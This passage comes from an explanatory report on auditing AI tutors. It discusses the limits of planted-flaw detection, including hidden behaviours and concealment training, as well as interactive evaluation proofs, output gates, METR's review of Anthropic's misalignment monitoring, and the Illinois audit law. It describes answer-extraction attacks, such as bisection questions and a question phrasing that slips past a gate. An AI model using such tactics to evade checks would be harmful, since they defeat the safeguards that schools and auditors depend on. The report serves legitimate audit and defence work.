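The low scores for white-box tools also depend on how well this agent used them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored or misread useful evidence from a tool, so a more capable auditor might learn more from the same access.

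### What a detection rate applies to

An auditor's success with planted flaws is evidence about flaws of the same kind, planted in the same way. In *AuditBench*, the agent with ordinary chat identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best black-box tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

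The 96% in the stroke study likewise applies to large flaws of three kinds named in the instructions. A simple script, written by people who knew what to look for, found all 24. Neither result shows how well the auditor would find a kind of flaw that nobody had told it about.

Suppose an auditor finds 96% of flaws of the kinds it has practised on, but half the flaws in real tutors are of other kinds. Its overall detection rate could then be anywhere from 48% to 98%, depending on how many of the other flaws it finds. Planting more flaws can narrow this range only if they include those other kinds, and people can't deliberately plant a kind of flaw that no one has thought of.

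Planting a flaw is still a good way for the school to check its own testers. A teacher could set up a bare model that guides students properly but fills in every answer when someone pastes a worksheet, then ask colleagues to test it without telling them about the trigger. If they miss the trigger, they would probably miss it in the commercial tutor too.

### Letting the owner do most of the evaluation

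A company that won't share its weights might agree to do most of the testing itself. The school wouldn't have to trust the company's results, because it could check some of them. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, work out how many it has to check. Their simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor draws a large random sample of test inputs and sends them to the owner.
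2. The owner runs the model on all of them, grades the results and returns a verdict on each.
3. The auditor checks that the verdicts add up to the rate that the owner claims.
4. The auditor picks a few inputs at random, evaluates them independently and compares the verdicts.

Suppose the company reports that its tutor made the student's next step clear in 70% of 5,000 test conversations. If the true figure for those conversations is 68% or less, at least 2% of the verdicts must be false. By checking 149 conversations at random, the school has a 95% chance of finding at least one false verdict (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹). The company has to return all its verdicts before it learns which conversations the school will check, so it can't tailor them to the sample.

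The saving grows as the auditor tries to detect smaller errors. To detect an error of size g, the owner must run a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g², and the auditor a number proportional to 1/g. Halving g therefore quadruples the owner's evaluations and doubles the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can improve on these growth rates.

Interactive proofs help less with rare failures, because a school that finds no leaks in 99 of its own conversations can already certify a leak rate of at most 3%. They are more useful for common behaviours, such as giving clear next steps, where an auditor working alone would need thousands of conversations to detect an error of two percentage points.

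The saving also applies only to running and grading conversations, not to collecting the inputs. If the inputs have to come from real students, the auditor still needs the full sample. If a program generates them, both sides can seed it with the same public random number, such as a lottery result, and the auditor needs to generate only the cases it checks. But the result then applies to simulated students rather than real ones.

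The most serious obstacle for a tutor is honest disagreement about grades. Couteau and colleagues show that their protocol for this case works only if the error is more than twice the average disagreement between the two graders. In the earlier example, two teachers disagreed on 8 of 100 conversations. If the school and the company disagreed as often, the protocol could detect only errors larger than 16 percentage points. The two sides would need a much clearer rubric before the school could use the company's work.

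The school would also have to trust that the company didn't change the model during the process. The protocol also treats each verdict as fixed, but a tutor may leak the answer in one run and withhold it in the next. The school could avoid that problem by grading the company's transcripts instead of repeating the conversations, but then it would have to trust that the transcripts were genuine.

### Verifying a gate instead of the model

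If the school can't verify a tutor, it could put the tutor behind software that it can verify. In Kadir's system, the tutor drafts a reply, and a gate checks it against the level of help the student is allowed. The gate releases the reply if it passes. If it fails, or the check itself breaks down, the student gets a prewritten reply instead.

The gate guarantees that the tutor's own words never reach a student without passing the checks. This follows from the gate's code, so it holds whatever the model writes, even if the company replaces the model. An auditor can confirm it by reading the code and the logs, without seeing the model's weights.

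Outside the model, the school has to trust that the stored answers are correct, that the records of who may see a worked answer are genuine, and that no reply can bypass the gate. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover leaks that the checks miss. Kadir revised a rule-based checker until it classified all 200 cases in one test set correctly, but it caught none of the leaks in 200 new cases. A language model used as a second check caught 83% of those leaks.

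With both checks in place, Kadir tried 480 sequences of messages designed to extract answers. At least two of three AI judges found a leak in 8 of them, down from 42. In four of those eight, the student narrowed the answer down by bisection, asking, for example, "Is it more than 50?" and then "Is it more than 25?" Each reply may look harmless, but seven truthful answers are enough to identify any whole number from 1 to 100.

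The judges probably missed other leaks. Three people rated a subset of the same conversations, and a majority found leaks in 32 of 117 without the gate and 16 of 119 with it. They also rated the gated replies 0.5 to 0.75 points less helpful on a five-point scale.

Some gates check even less. *ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a programming tutor that has to put its question and its answer in separate fields. When the tutor is supposed to withhold the answer, a program rejects any reply whose answer field isn't empty. All the replies passed under each of the three guiding strategies tested. But the program doesn't judge the wording of the question, so a tutor could give away the answer by asking "Doesn't this line double x?" and still pass.

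The school can't insert a gate between its students and ChatGPT's study mode. It would need a tutor built on an API, or a supplier willing to add a gate and show the school the code. The school would still have to sample conversations to certify a leak rate, because reading the gate's code wouldn't show how many leaks its checks miss.

### Company documents and audit law

Internal documents can change an auditor's conclusions even if the auditor never tests the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). The reviewers work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their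 best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Nobody could have learned this by querying Claude, because it concerned what Anthropic would notice if a model misbehaved. For a tutor, the equivalent documents might be the company's leak counts, complaints from teachers, and a history of changes to the hidden instructions. If the history showed that the company loosened the instructions in October, the school would know which conversations to test next.

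An auditor who relies on documents depends on the company to supply them and may need its permission to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions. METR worked under different terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. A school that uses confidential documents should ask for the same right, so that parents know when part of the evidence is hidden.

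Illinois will make some access of this kind compulsory in 2028. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law firm Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Act broadly follows the laws of California and New York but is the only one of the three to require an independent audit.

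The Act sets these requirements for the auditor:

- The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.
- The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.
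- The report must also describe the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes under the Act. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with any permitted redactions, and it must generally describe and justify what it removed.

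These audits examine how a developer manages catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The school won't learn from such an audit whether a tutor leaks answers. The Act also has no explicit rule on whether the auditor may query the model or inspect its weights, so this access may depend on what counts as "reasonably necessary".

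### Matching the request to the claim

The school should decide what it wants to claim before it asks for access, because some of the most useful claims can be supported with only the system's replies and good records of what students send.

| Claim about the tutor | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|
| It leaked the answer in this conversation | The transcript |
| It leaks in at most 3% of our students' conversations | Black-box, plus records that show what students send |
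| Changing the student's name alters the leak rate by no more than 4 points | Black-box, with paired conversations |
| It has changed noticeably since September | Black-box, plus replies saved in September |
| It runs on the model that the supplier names | Black-box, plus a trusted source of that model's replies |
| The company's figure for clear next steps is accurate | Black-box, plus the company's verdict on each conversation and close agreement on grading |
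| One particular message produces a leak less than once in a million times | Black-box with about three million replies, or grey-box with the probability of every token |
| Every reply passes a gate's checks before a student sees it | Outside-the-box: the gate's code and details of how the supplier has installed it |
| The model leaks answers but a filter removes them | Grey-box: replies from before and after the filter |
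| The company trained it to guide students instead of relying on instructions | Outside-the-box: training records |
| It withholds answers because it has worked out what the student knows | White-box, with experiments on its internal activity |
| No message could ever make it leak | No form of access is known to be enough |
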